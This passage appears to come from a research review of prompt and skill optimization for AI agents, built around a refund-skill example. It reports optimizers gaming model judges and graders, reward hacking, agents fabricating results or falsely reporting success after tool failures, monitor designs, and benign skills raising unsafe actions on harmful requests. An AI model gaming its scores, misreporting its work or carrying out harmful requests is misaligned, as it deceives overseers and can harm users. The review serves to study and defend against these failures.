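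PROCTOR's defenses are weak here. A short deletion can pass every mechanical check, and a held-out set imported by the same program may contain the same error. A Teacher without knowledge of the tax rules would have no basis for rejecting the deletion. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' comments would have revealed the contradiction before optimization began. Anyone who deliberately corrupts labels could exploit the same weakness.

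### Writing for the judge

In another loop, a model judge decided whether the agent's explanations matched the reviewers' reasons. The optimizer added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

*PrefPO* (2026) independently found prompt optimizers exploiting their scoring criteria in tests on 148 difficult instruction-following tasks. One optimizer, TextGrad, changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which is easier to satisfy reliably but is not what the user asked for. A model judge flagged manipulation in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the PrefPO method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the difference between the optimizers is better evidence than either rate alone.

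Wahi tried to improve the code-rating judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and verification steps did not raise its exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, but this was a change from 25 to 28 matches on 54 repositories, based on single runs. A model calibrated against human experts on 15 of the repositories supplied the reference ratings for the other 39. The result suggests that output order is worth testing, but it is weak evidence that rewriting a rubric cannot work.

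A judge prompt tuned on a 15-repository subset reached 80% agreement there but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories. PROCTOR therefore sets aside held-out cases once, at the start, and never shows them to the models that diagnose, write or grade edits. On the hundred-case set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi treats this as evidence of real improvement, but there were only 19 held-out cases, so a 10.5-point gain means two more passes. Most other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and test sets with fewer than twenty cases had no held-out cases at all. Held-out cases also cannot reveal wording that exploits the judge if the same judge grades them, which is why the companion paper distinguishes new test cases from a second, independent evaluator.

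Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, examined what happens when a model judge replaces the reference answers in SkillOpt's gate. Their theory assumes that a judge without the correct answer must in effect solve the question itself and check whether the two answers agree. Let *c* be the probability that it solves the question and *k* the number of possible answers. The judge then approves a correct answer with probability *c*. If its own mistakes are spread evenly, it approves a wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

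AUC = ½ [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)]

This exceeds ½, the value that guessing gives, only if *c* > 1/*k*. The judge, Claude Sonnet, solved 26.7% of the mathematics questions with five options, which gives at most 0.54. The measured value was 0.49.

Chen and colleagues then let model judges decide which edits to accept. On mathematics, the final skills scored 0.238 with a judge, 0.350 with random decisions and 0.363 with reference answers. On factual questions, a judge that had passed a preliminary test of its signal accepted no edits that lowered performance, but it rejected 44% of the edits it should have accepted. Each condition had only two or three runs. SSO also relies on a model judge, and its success is compatible with these results if its judge was competent at SSO's tasks.

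### What PROCTOR leaves open

Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals over about fifty iterations. In six of them, rerunning the tests showed that an edit had lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, after passing the mechanical checks and getting the Teacher's approval. Two more edits exceeded the limit on new examples, but the Optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the mechanical check did. The log also includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it. The total of 13 therefore overstates the damage that automatic checks prevented.

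Wahi acknowledges remaining weaknesses. The Teacher is itself a model judge, and it reads text written to persuade it. After a rejection, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps a record of the objections, so it may learn what this Teacher accepts instead of writing a better edit. The scan for forbidden instructions misses wording that is not on its list. Wahi also has no mechanical remedy for a judge that treats a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term, or one that rejects a sound explanation because it lacks an expected phrase.

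A single-author report on small test sets can show that these failures occur in working systems, but not how often. Every model came from one family, most scores came from single runs, and the systems are not public. The report also has no control group to show whether PROCTOR prevents more errors than a simpler design.

Other work supports the basic finding. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the program optimizer AlphaEvolve, found that reward hacking was common even after a critique agent had screened the experiments. In one user's run, the system created a new list type and redefined its "length".

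### Why text is different

The companion paper compares three ways of optimizing against a faulty scorer: changing a model's weights, selecting the best of several outputs, and editing persistent text. Its example has five possible outputs and two scorers.

| Output | Frequency before optimization | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
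| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before optimization, the average true value is 0.31. Scorer A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while scorer B overrates a, the most common one.

Selection means drawing *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Under scorer A, eight draws usually include output c and rarely include e, so the average true value rises to 0.68. With 100 draws, the selected output is d 59% of the time and e 39% of the time, and the average falls to 0.29, below the starting point. With 4,096 draws, the selected output is almost always e.

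Wahi represents weight training by a formula that can shift probability freely among the outputs. Text editing gets a single dial with a limited range, which shifts probability toward either the a or the e end of the list. The exact specification gives these average true values:

| Method | Highest with A | At the end with A | At the end with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
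| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Text | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With scorer A, text does best at the end because the dial cannot turn far enough to make e the usual output. With scorer B, the overrated output is already common, so the dial can reach it even with a small range. Real instructions may not behave like a dial, so we can't use this example to rank the three methods by safety. But it does show that limiting an optimizer's reach protects only against errors outside that reach. A cap on edits restricts the optimizer even less, because one short instruction can greatly change an agent's behavior.

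When an optimizer writes an exploit into a skill, it affects every later task that loads the skill, whereas exploiting a scoring error through selection affects only the selected output. Even after the shop repaired the grader, its agent would keep telling customers "refund complete" after failed payments until someone removed that line from the skill. Weight changes persist in the same way.

Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested how much it helps that people can read an optimized prompt. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scores. One score rewarded agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI advice and correcting those of skeptical users. The optimized prompt explicitly described how to recognize each kind of user and which stance to take. When another model deleted the exploitative passages, reward hacking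 fell, though leftover phrases still induced some in a few cases. The legitimate improvements generally remained. Biddulph and colleagues also found that if a model already exploits a score without being told to, the optimized prompt may never mention the exploit, so a reviewer would have no passage to delete.

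## From skill text to tool call: skipped steps and unverified calls

Even a well-written skill has no effect until an agent turns its sentences into tool calls. To use the refund skill, the agent must recognize that a customer wants money back, load the file, carry out the four steps, keep the refund within the order total and confirm that the payment posted. It can fail at any of these points and still send the same closing message it would send after a successful refund.

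A harness can log that an agent loaded a skill, but the entry does not show what the agent did with it. *Skill Coverage* (2026) restates each rule as a testable requirement that the agent shall behave in a certain way when a condition holds. A run tests the rule only if the condition arises. For example, one rule in the refund skill would read, "When the lookup finds no order, the agent shall hand the case to a member of staff." A thousand runs with valid order numbers would never test it. *SIGIL* (2026), which compiles skills into code, similarly holds that a requirement's presence in the prompt does not establish that the agent followed it.

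### Triggering, compliance and boundaries

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured the stages separately. They paired 79 published skills with 177 tasks and ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Skills loaded in stages, so each agent had to open the file to read the procedure. The researchers then scored the trajectory on three measures:

- Trigger (*g*) is 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill and 0 if it did not.
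- Compliance (*C*) is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed actions that the agent carried out.
- Boundary (*B*) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected.

The combined score is

SU = *g* × (0.7*C* + 0.3*B*)

If the steps had equal weight, an agent that opened the refund skill, followed three of its four steps and stayed within the refund limit would score 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. An agent that never opened the file would score zero, even if it happened to do everything right.

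GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest average, 0.613, and Kimi-K2.6 in the same harness had the lowest, 0.190. In the table, compliance and boundary cover only runs where the agent opened the skill.

| Model and harness | Trigger | Compliance | Boundary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 0.972 | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Codex | 0.881 | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.559 |
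| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0.966 | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.503 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 0.324 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.6-Max, Codex | 0.684 | 0.304 | 0.571 | 0.238 |
| Kimi-K2.6, Claude Code | 0.337 | 0.576 | 0.464 | 0.190 |

The low scores have different causes. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in only a third of its Claude Code runs, but when it did, it followed the skill as well as any model in the study. Qwen3.6-Max in Codex opened the right skill twice as often but carried out less than a third of what it prescribed. Putting the whole skill into the initial instructions helped agents recognize that it applied, but barely changed how well they followed it. Compliance also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 13.5 points lower on compliance in Codex than in Claude Code. A shop that tested its refund skill in one harness would have to test it again in another.

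No configuration averaged more than 0.638 on compliance. The shop cannot work out from this average how often an agent completes a whole procedure. If an agent carried out each of the refund skill's four steps with probability 0.638, independently of the others, it would complete all four in 17% of runs. If it instead did either all four steps or none in each run, the figure would be 64%.

Han and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard by removing every requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill, so these figures probably understate how careful agents are in ordinary work. This filter might exclude a requirement to look up an order before refunding it, for example, because a sensible agent would do that anyway. Scores for single runs are also noisy. When the same judge rescored 83 runs three times, agreement on the combined score was only moderate (an intraclass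 correlation of 0.53), though the ranking of models hardly changed.

Averaged over all runs, agents in every configuration followed prohibitions more reliably than they completed procedures. If that pattern holds, an agent would be more likely to skip the final status check than to refund too much. Security and compliance skills were the exception and had the lowest boundary scores of any category.

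Han and colleagues also wrote 53 tasks that shared a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, among the best at using skills, were also the most likely to open one unnecessarily, although the models differed on only nine of the tasks. In the shop, a customer who only asked how long refunds take might trigger the refund procedure.

Following a skill halfway may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs with skills to runs on the same tasks without them. Agents with skills completed less of the task than agents without them when their combined score was below about 0.5, and more when it was above. The researchers attribute the losses to agents committing to the skill's tools or format and then failing to complete the procedure. But a run that goes badly for some other reason would also score low on both measures, so the comparison does not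 prove that partial compliance caused the losses.

### Skills that agents retrieve and then ignore

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) tested 17 models on short coding and mathematics tasks, with and without a searchable bank of eight or nine skills. It measured the effect of access to skills only on tasks where the agent retrieved one. If access turned *b* failures into successes and *c* successes into failures across *n* such tasks, the effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

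Of 233 DeepSeek-V3.2 runs, the skills changed 8 from failure to success and 45 from success to failure, a net effect of −15.9 percentage points. Of 196 Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite runs, they changed 5 to success and 40 to failure, a net effect of −17.9 points. Chance differences between runs would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so they cannot explain results this lopsided.

A model labeled 64.4% of DeepSeek's spoiled answers and 72.5% of Gemini's as ignoring the retrieved skill text, and 6.7% and 12.5%, respectively, as misapplying it. Human annotators agreed only modestly on these fine distinctions, but they agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer had engaged with the skill at all.

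A skill may do harm even when the agent ignores it. When Cho and Park replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, retrieval still lowered success by 10.2 points for DeepSeek and 5.0 for Gemini. This suggests that the search and the extra text disrupt the work whatever the text contains. Both models are well behind the current frontier, and the effect varied widely. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained 15.5 points on one of the coding benchmarks.

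Comparing success rates across different tasks can hide such losses. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate was 14.2 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it did not. But on the tasks where it retrieved one, its success rate was 39.4 points lower than on the same tasks without skills. The model tended to retrieve skills for problems it could already solve.

### Four kinds of unverified call

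When an agent skips a check, the consequences depend on what the check would have established. The refund skill can go wrong in four ways:

| What the agent fails to check | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|
| That someone has authorized the call | The agent calls `issue_refund` before the customer has agreed to the amount |
| That the preconditions hold and the arguments are right | The agent refunds $38.00 without looking up the order, which the shop already refunded last week |
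| That the result means what the agent takes it to mean | The tool returns "accepted" and the agent announces that the refund is complete |
| That a tool returned the result at all | The agent reports the status as "posted" without having received any status |

The evidence on authorization is the thinnest. Han and colleagues' boundary score comes closest to measuring it, but the score covers only what a skill forbids, such as a banned command. An agent can respect every prohibition and still act without permission. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, compared published skills that served the same tasks and derived 17 practices for writing them. One is to state the required permissions and explain how to confirm access. That would establish whether the agent can use the payment system, but not whether the customer has approved the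 transaction.

Precondition checks are often missing because the skill relies on an assumption it doesn't state. One skill in Cheng and colleagues' study converted medical measurements between units, but it required the agent to know each value's unit. The task supplied values in mixed units without labels, so the agent had to work out the units first. The refund skill makes a similar assumption about currency. If the shop began to sell in euros, an agent could copy the number 38.00 correctly and still send the wrong amount.

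### What agents do when a tool fails

Tool failures show whether agents check their results, because the right response is often to admit that no answer is available. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the tool's failure from the agent's subsequent report of success without supporting evidence. A plain failure rate would combine the two. A shop can usually repair a failed refund if the agent reports the failure, but may not learn of it if the agent says the refund is complete.

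Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this second event in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave agents 30 tasks in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were obvious, such as a timeout or a denied permission, while others returned data that looked normal but was incomplete. Every task had another route to the answer. They ran four models three times per condition, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

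Overall, agents answered correctly in 45.6% of these runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. Fabrication ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that often works around faults can still fabricate when it fails to.

An answer counts as "fabricated" here if it states a wrong or unsupported value, even if that value came straight from a tool. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows and the agent added them up without checking the result. Truncated data of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for denied permissions.

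Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned content was responsible for fabrication by keeping the failing call the same and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The paper calls the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or never. This comparison is weaker evidence because truncated results never visibly fail, so runs with truncated results fall in the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

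The researchers then added a monitor, a second and stronger model that reads the run after an error appears and can send corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output and recalculates sums, averages and counts. The monitor model then checks whether the answer still addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. The table compares this monitor with other changes to the same experiment.

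| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without the final model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning before acting | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor cut fabrication by more than a third but added 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's 11 steps. Some of the gain in correct answers may be due to advice from a stronger model. The monitor helped least with truncated data. It acts only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 truncated-data runs. The code checks also pass a total that the agent computed correctly from the rows it received, even though other rows are missing.

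An instruction to be honest has the same weakness, since an agent that has not noticed the gap believes its answer. The refund skill's fourth step is different because `get_refund_status` supplies new evidence about the payment itself. A check of the $38.00 figure against the tools' output would pass whether or not the payment posted.

### Results that no tool returned

Agents also state results that appear in no tool's output. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, depending on the prompt, agents responded to 10% to 25% of failed calls by asserting a value they did not have or inventing a reason for withholding it. Almost all the variation came from whether the tool's response signaled the failure. When it did, agents generally reported it honestly. None of the nine production prompts the study audited included instructions for handling a tool failure.

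Adding one sentence that named a failure state reduced dishonest reports about tenfold. The honesty instruction tested by Kaynar and colleagues had a far smaller effect, but the two experiments differ. The added sentence gave agents a specific way to report a failure, and Kaynar and colleagues also counted wrong answers that agents had computed from truncated data. The shop could add a line such as "If the status check fails, report the refund status as UNKNOWN." A text search for "UNKNOWN" could then find every affected conversation.

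The harness can also produce false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models, most of them now old, and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs it classed as semantically wrong. Among such runs by proprietary models, 469 contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote both a tool request and a final answer in one output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run before the tool could execute.

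In the shop, the model might write a request to call `issue_refund` and add "Your refund is complete" underneath. The harness would send the message to the customer without issuing the refund. Rewriting the skill might not help, but the shop could program the harness to stop the model after each tool request and wait for the result.

### Failures that skills cause, and failures they prevent

Han and colleagues, like Cho and Park, mostly studied agents that depart from a skill, but an agent can also fail because it follows one. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for such cases by running Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none, using the same harness and grader. They counted a functional failure when a run with the skill failed and a run without it, or with a similar skill, passed. They counted an efficiency regression when both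 runs passed but the skill increased token use and time, and more than doubled at least one.

After discarding doubtful and duplicate cases, Dong and colleagues attributed 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency failures to skills, 307 in total. These cases were selected from a large pool of comparisons, so they show how skills cause harm but not how often. In 87 of the 125 functional failures, the successful run used a different skill, so the comparison shows only that one skill did worse than another, not that it did worse than no skill.

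In 86 of the functional failures, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. The others came from files in the wrong place (24), mismatched software environments (13), and skills that did not apply to the task (2). One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent with the skill computed the ratio without multiplying by 100. In another, the skill's example showed how to configure document retrieval but not the model, and the agent omitted the required model settings. The refund skill could mislead in the same way if its only example refunded the full price of an order and a customer returned one of two items.

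Excessive verification was the largest category of efficiency regression, with 67 cases. In these cases, the skill led the agent to repeat tests, rebuild software or work through a checklist after it had produced the main result. Another 43 cases came from the length of the skill's text, and 30 from needlessly heavy procedures.

The word "excessive" needs some care because Dong and colleagues looked for efficiency regressions only among pairs in which both runs passed. If a check had caught an error that made the other run fail, the pair would have been excluded. The 67 cases therefore show that checks can reduce efficiency when nothing is wrong, but not how useful the same checks are when there is an error to catch.

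Skills still help on average. Cheng and colleagues tested 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses, and skills raised the pass rate in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each condition had only three runs. In one clear example, a scheduling skill favored a mathematical solver, and DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skill but timed out in all three with it. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skill, and in one of them it switched from the solver to a simpler method when the solver's process ended early.

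*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 runs without a skill with 528 matched runs that had one, to identify which errors skills prevent. Each skill was distilled from records of earlier attempts. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, and wrongly formatted outputs from 7.4% to 3.2%. Execution and verification failures as a whole fell from 37.3% to 23.5%. One would expect a written procedure to prevent these errors, because the agent no longer has to rediscover which package to install or which file format to use.

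New errors offset much of this gain. Agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of the runs with skills, and overall success rose only from 59.1% to 61.9%. The 61.9% average includes skills distilled entirely from failed attempts. On one benchmark, skills from five successful attempts raised an agent's success from 59% to 75%, while skills from five failures lowered it to 52%. Skills also barely reduced one kind of missing check, in which the agent inspected its work without running it (from 12.5% to 11.7%).

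### Why a cheaper skill may check less

These results suggest that optimizing skills for speed or low cost favors removing checks, even ones that the shop would want to keep, though none of the experiments tested this directly. A check uses tokens and time in every run but helps only when something has gone wrong. Cheng and colleagues describe a system, SkillMOO, that already optimizes sets of skills for both pass rate and running cost.

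Suppose the shop's score deducts *k* for each extra tool call. Let *q* be the share of practice refunds that the payment system accepts but never posts, and *d* the score lost when the agent wrongly announces one as complete. Deleting the status check raises the average score if

*k* > *q* × *d*

If one refund in 200 fails this way, and the score subtracts 1 point for each false announcement and 0.01 for each extra call, the deletion gains 0.01 points per refund and loses 0.005 on average. It would therefore raise the score, but only because the score gives a customer's missing money the same weight as a hundred status checks. A small test set makes the problem worse. Forty randomly chosen refunds would include no such failure 82% of the time, and then any penalty for tool calls would favor the deletion.

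An optimizer has no incentive to remove checks that raise its score by more than their cost lowers it. Zhou and colleagues' optimizers, whose score did not include cost, often added instructions to verify. An optimizer whose score includes cost might also remove only the repeated tests that Dong and colleagues considered excessive, which would be an improvement.

The last row of Kaynar and colleagues' results is the closest evidence that a score could fail to reflect the difference. Without written reasoning, agents gave correct answers about as often as before (45.5% against 45.6%), but fabrication rose by 8.3 points as honest failures became confident wrong answers. If a score counted only correct answers and token use, the two versions would rate about equally on accuracy, and whichever used fewer tokens would rank higher. To avoid this, the shop would have to score a false report of success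 below an honest report of failure.

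## Why skills learned from harmless tasks can raise unsafe actions

The experiments so far mostly gave agents legitimate tasks. Suppose instead that a customer tells the shop's agent that her kettle works but she wants to claim it arrived broken and get her $38.00 back. The agent should refuse. But her message matches the refund skill's description, and all four steps would succeed, since the order exists, she agrees to the amount and the payment posts. None of the skill's checks cover whether the claim is honest.

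Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested whether benign skills make agents more likely to act on harmful requests. They count a skill as benign if it describes a procedure for a harmless purpose and contains no harmful goal or intentionally unsafe instruction. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent in a simulated household to microwave a cellphone. Without a skill, the agent identifies the hazard and refuses. With a benign skill in its context, it recognizes the hazard but microwaves the phone anyway.

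### The same requests with and without skills

The study used 316 pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), has explicitly malicious tasks that take several tool calls, such as finding a forger online and ordering a fake passport (101 pairs).
- LPS-Bench, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), has long computer tasks with simulated tools (65 pairs).
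- *SafeAgentBench* (2024) has household tasks in a simulator, some of them hazardous (150 pairs).

The five models were Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano, all small or mid-sized. Each agent attempted the same requests with and without skills, while its system prompt, tools and permissions stayed the same. A search program chose the three most relevant skills and put their full text into the context, so the agent did not have to decide whether to open them.

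Most of the experiments used skills distilled from successful runs on other harmless tasks. A program cut each run into sequences of two to five actions and replaced names and values with placeholders. GPT-5.4-nano then wrote up each sequence as a procedure without seeing the request behind the original run. In one example, the procedure is to download an image, edit it, post it on Instagram and confirm that the post succeeded.

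The table shows averages over the five models, without and with skills.

| Benchmark | Harmless tasks solved | Unsafe action rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 32.6% → 44.7% |
| AgentHarm | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% | 10.3% → 12.7% |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% | 33.0% → 37.0% |
| All three | 53.7% → 64.0% | 43.1% → 53.4% | 25.3% → 31.4% |

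Skills raised both accuracy on harmless tasks and the unsafe action rate on harmful requests by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If skills made no difference and the combinations were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 tries. The combinations are not independent, because the models faced the same requests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Individual increases are less certain. For example, Nemotron's rise of 1.2 points on LPS-Bench amounts to about one request. The agents already took unsafe actions in 43% of runs without any skill.

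The study counts unsafe actions and completed harm separately because an agent can do damage and still fail at the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a stranger's home address and then send her a threat. If the agent publishes the address but cannot send the threat, the attack has failed even though the address is online. With skills, gpt-oss-20b's unsafe action rate on AgentHarm rose from 8.4% to 13.5%, while its attack success rate stayed at 6.9%. Across the study, about half of the paired runs that became unsafe with skills never completed the harmful objective. Chen and colleagues similarly had LPS-Bench judge the whole record of a run, because an early unsafe decision can lead to serious actions later and the final outcome may not reveal it.

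Skills can raise unsafe actions even when people write them by hand, without distillation or optimization. Zhang and colleagues also tested a bank of ordinary workflow procedures that experts wrote without using any agent's runs. These skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7. A bank that combined them with distilled skills raised accuracy by 11.4 points and the unsafe action rate by 13.0.

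### A hundred edits selected on harmless tasks

Zhang and colleagues also measured how unsafe actions change when a validation gate scores only harmless tasks. For each of the five models, they ran 100 editing steps on AgentHarm's harmless tasks and 100 on SafeAgentBench's, starting from the distilled skills. GPT-5.4-nano proposed the revisions. The gate accepted a revision only if it raised the average score on harmless validation tasks by at least 0.01 without lowering the share of tasks completed in full. Every ten steps, the researchers ran the harmful requests but did not use the results for editing or selection.

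Between the first bank and the last, performance on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 and the attack success rate by 5.4. Every final bank produced a higher unsafe action rate than the bank it started from. These increases were in addition to the effect of adding skills at all.

Editing the skills did less damage relative to its benefit than adding them had. On the same two benchmarks, adding the distilled skills had raised accuracy by about 9 points and unsafe actions by 10.9 points, more than twice the increase in unsafe actions from editing. Adding skills had raised completed harm by less, 7.2 points, whereas editing raised completed harm by half a point more than it raised unsafe actions. The edits may have helped agents finish harmful tasks they would have started anyway, but so small a difference is weak evidence for this.

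The experiment has no comparison bank that went through 100 edits without the gate. Selecting for performance on harmless tasks did not prevent the rise in unsafe actions, but the experiment does not show that selection caused it, because 100 unselected edits might have had a similar effect.

### Relevant skills and their procedures

To find out what in a skill matters, Zhang and colleagues first varied the text that the agent received with each harmful request. They used the three matched skills, three random skills from the same bank, or neutral text of the same length that was unrelated to the task. They tested all five models. The table gives average unsafe action rates and includes runs without skills for comparison.

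| Benchmark | No skill | Neutral text | Random skills | Matched skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 55.2% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| AgentHarm | 24.7% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| LPS-Bench | 49.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| All three | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.4% | 53.4% |

Matched skills produced the highest rate in all 15 combinations, so a longer context cannot explain the effect. On average, random skills were no worse than no skill. They raised the rate on SafeAgentBench, however, perhaps because household procedures share so many actions that a random one often applies. For example, a skill for finding and slicing an object begins with finding it, which most household tasks require.

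The next tests used only Qwen3-30B. After the search chose the matched skills, the researchers removed either the numbered procedure or the surrounding description from each one. In another condition, they replaced each skill with the trajectory it came from.

| Text given to Qwen3-30B | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
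| Skill without its description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Skill without its procedure | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Source trajectory | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Most of the increase in unsafe actions seems to come from the skill's procedure. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the unsafe action rate was 49% without a skill, 48% with the description alone, 60% with the procedure alone and 61% with the full skill. But text length could explain some of the difference, because removing the procedure also shortens the text and the researchers did not match the lengths.

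The source trajectories produced lower rates than the skills distilled from them on all three benchmarks, although both record the same experience. The gap on LPS-Bench is only four requests out of 65. Distillation changes wording, structure, length and level of detail all at once, so the test cannot show which of these matters. The test also used only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

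### Harmless experience kept in memory

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, found a similar effect with agent memory. Agent memory stores lessons from past tasks and adds the relevant ones to the context. The study tested seven models, some much larger than those in the skill study. In one set-up, the agents used workflows that a program had extracted beforehand from harmless tasks. In the other, they added lessons to memory as they worked.

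With the extracted workflows, the attack success rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the agent more remembered lessons at once made it less safe, even though every lesson was harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons added during use with a longer version of the system instructions. GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 51% to 38%, close to its original 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 22% back to 17%. This agrees with the neutral-text test. However, the longer instructions elaborated on the original ones, including their constraints, so they may have reminded the agents of the rules as well as adding length.

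### More able, or less likely to refuse?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a benign skill can help an agent carry out a harmful request because both need the same operations. A skill might also make the agent less likely to refuse. These two effects can be written as factors of the unsafe action rate:

UAR = *a* × *v*

Here *a* is the share of harmful requests that the agent attempts, and *v* is the share of those attempts in which it carries out a violation. An agent with *a* = 60% and *v* = 72% carries out violations on 43% of harmful requests. A skill could increase this to 53% by raising *a* to 74% or by raising *v* to 89%. The study reports neither *a* nor *v*, so its headline result fits both explanations.

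Agents that gained more on harmless tasks tended to show smaller rises in unsafe actions, with a correlation of about −0.6 between the two gains across the 15 results. On LPS-Bench, skills raised Mistral's accuracy by only 1.5 points and its unsafe action rate by 16.4, while Nemotron gained 23.7 points in accuracy and 1.2 in unsafe actions. This is evidence against the simple explanation that greater ability is the main cause of the rise in unsafe actions, which would predict the opposite pattern. The evidence is too weak to refute that explanation, because the 15 results are noisy and come from three different benchmarks, and Nemotron's unsafe action rate on LPS-Bench was already 65.5% without skills.

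The importance of the procedure suggests that skills raise unsafe actions by making the agent more able, since a procedure tells it how to proceed. But a list of steps can also work as an instruction to begin. The effect of relevance has more than one possible explanation too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) gave conversational agents harmless memories on themes such as financial stress. Compliance with harmful requests rose mainly when the memory and the request shared a theme, and the paper's explanation is that the memory made the request look justified. Such memories supply a reason for the request but no method for carrying it out, so matched skills could raise unsafe actions more than random ones without making the agent more able.

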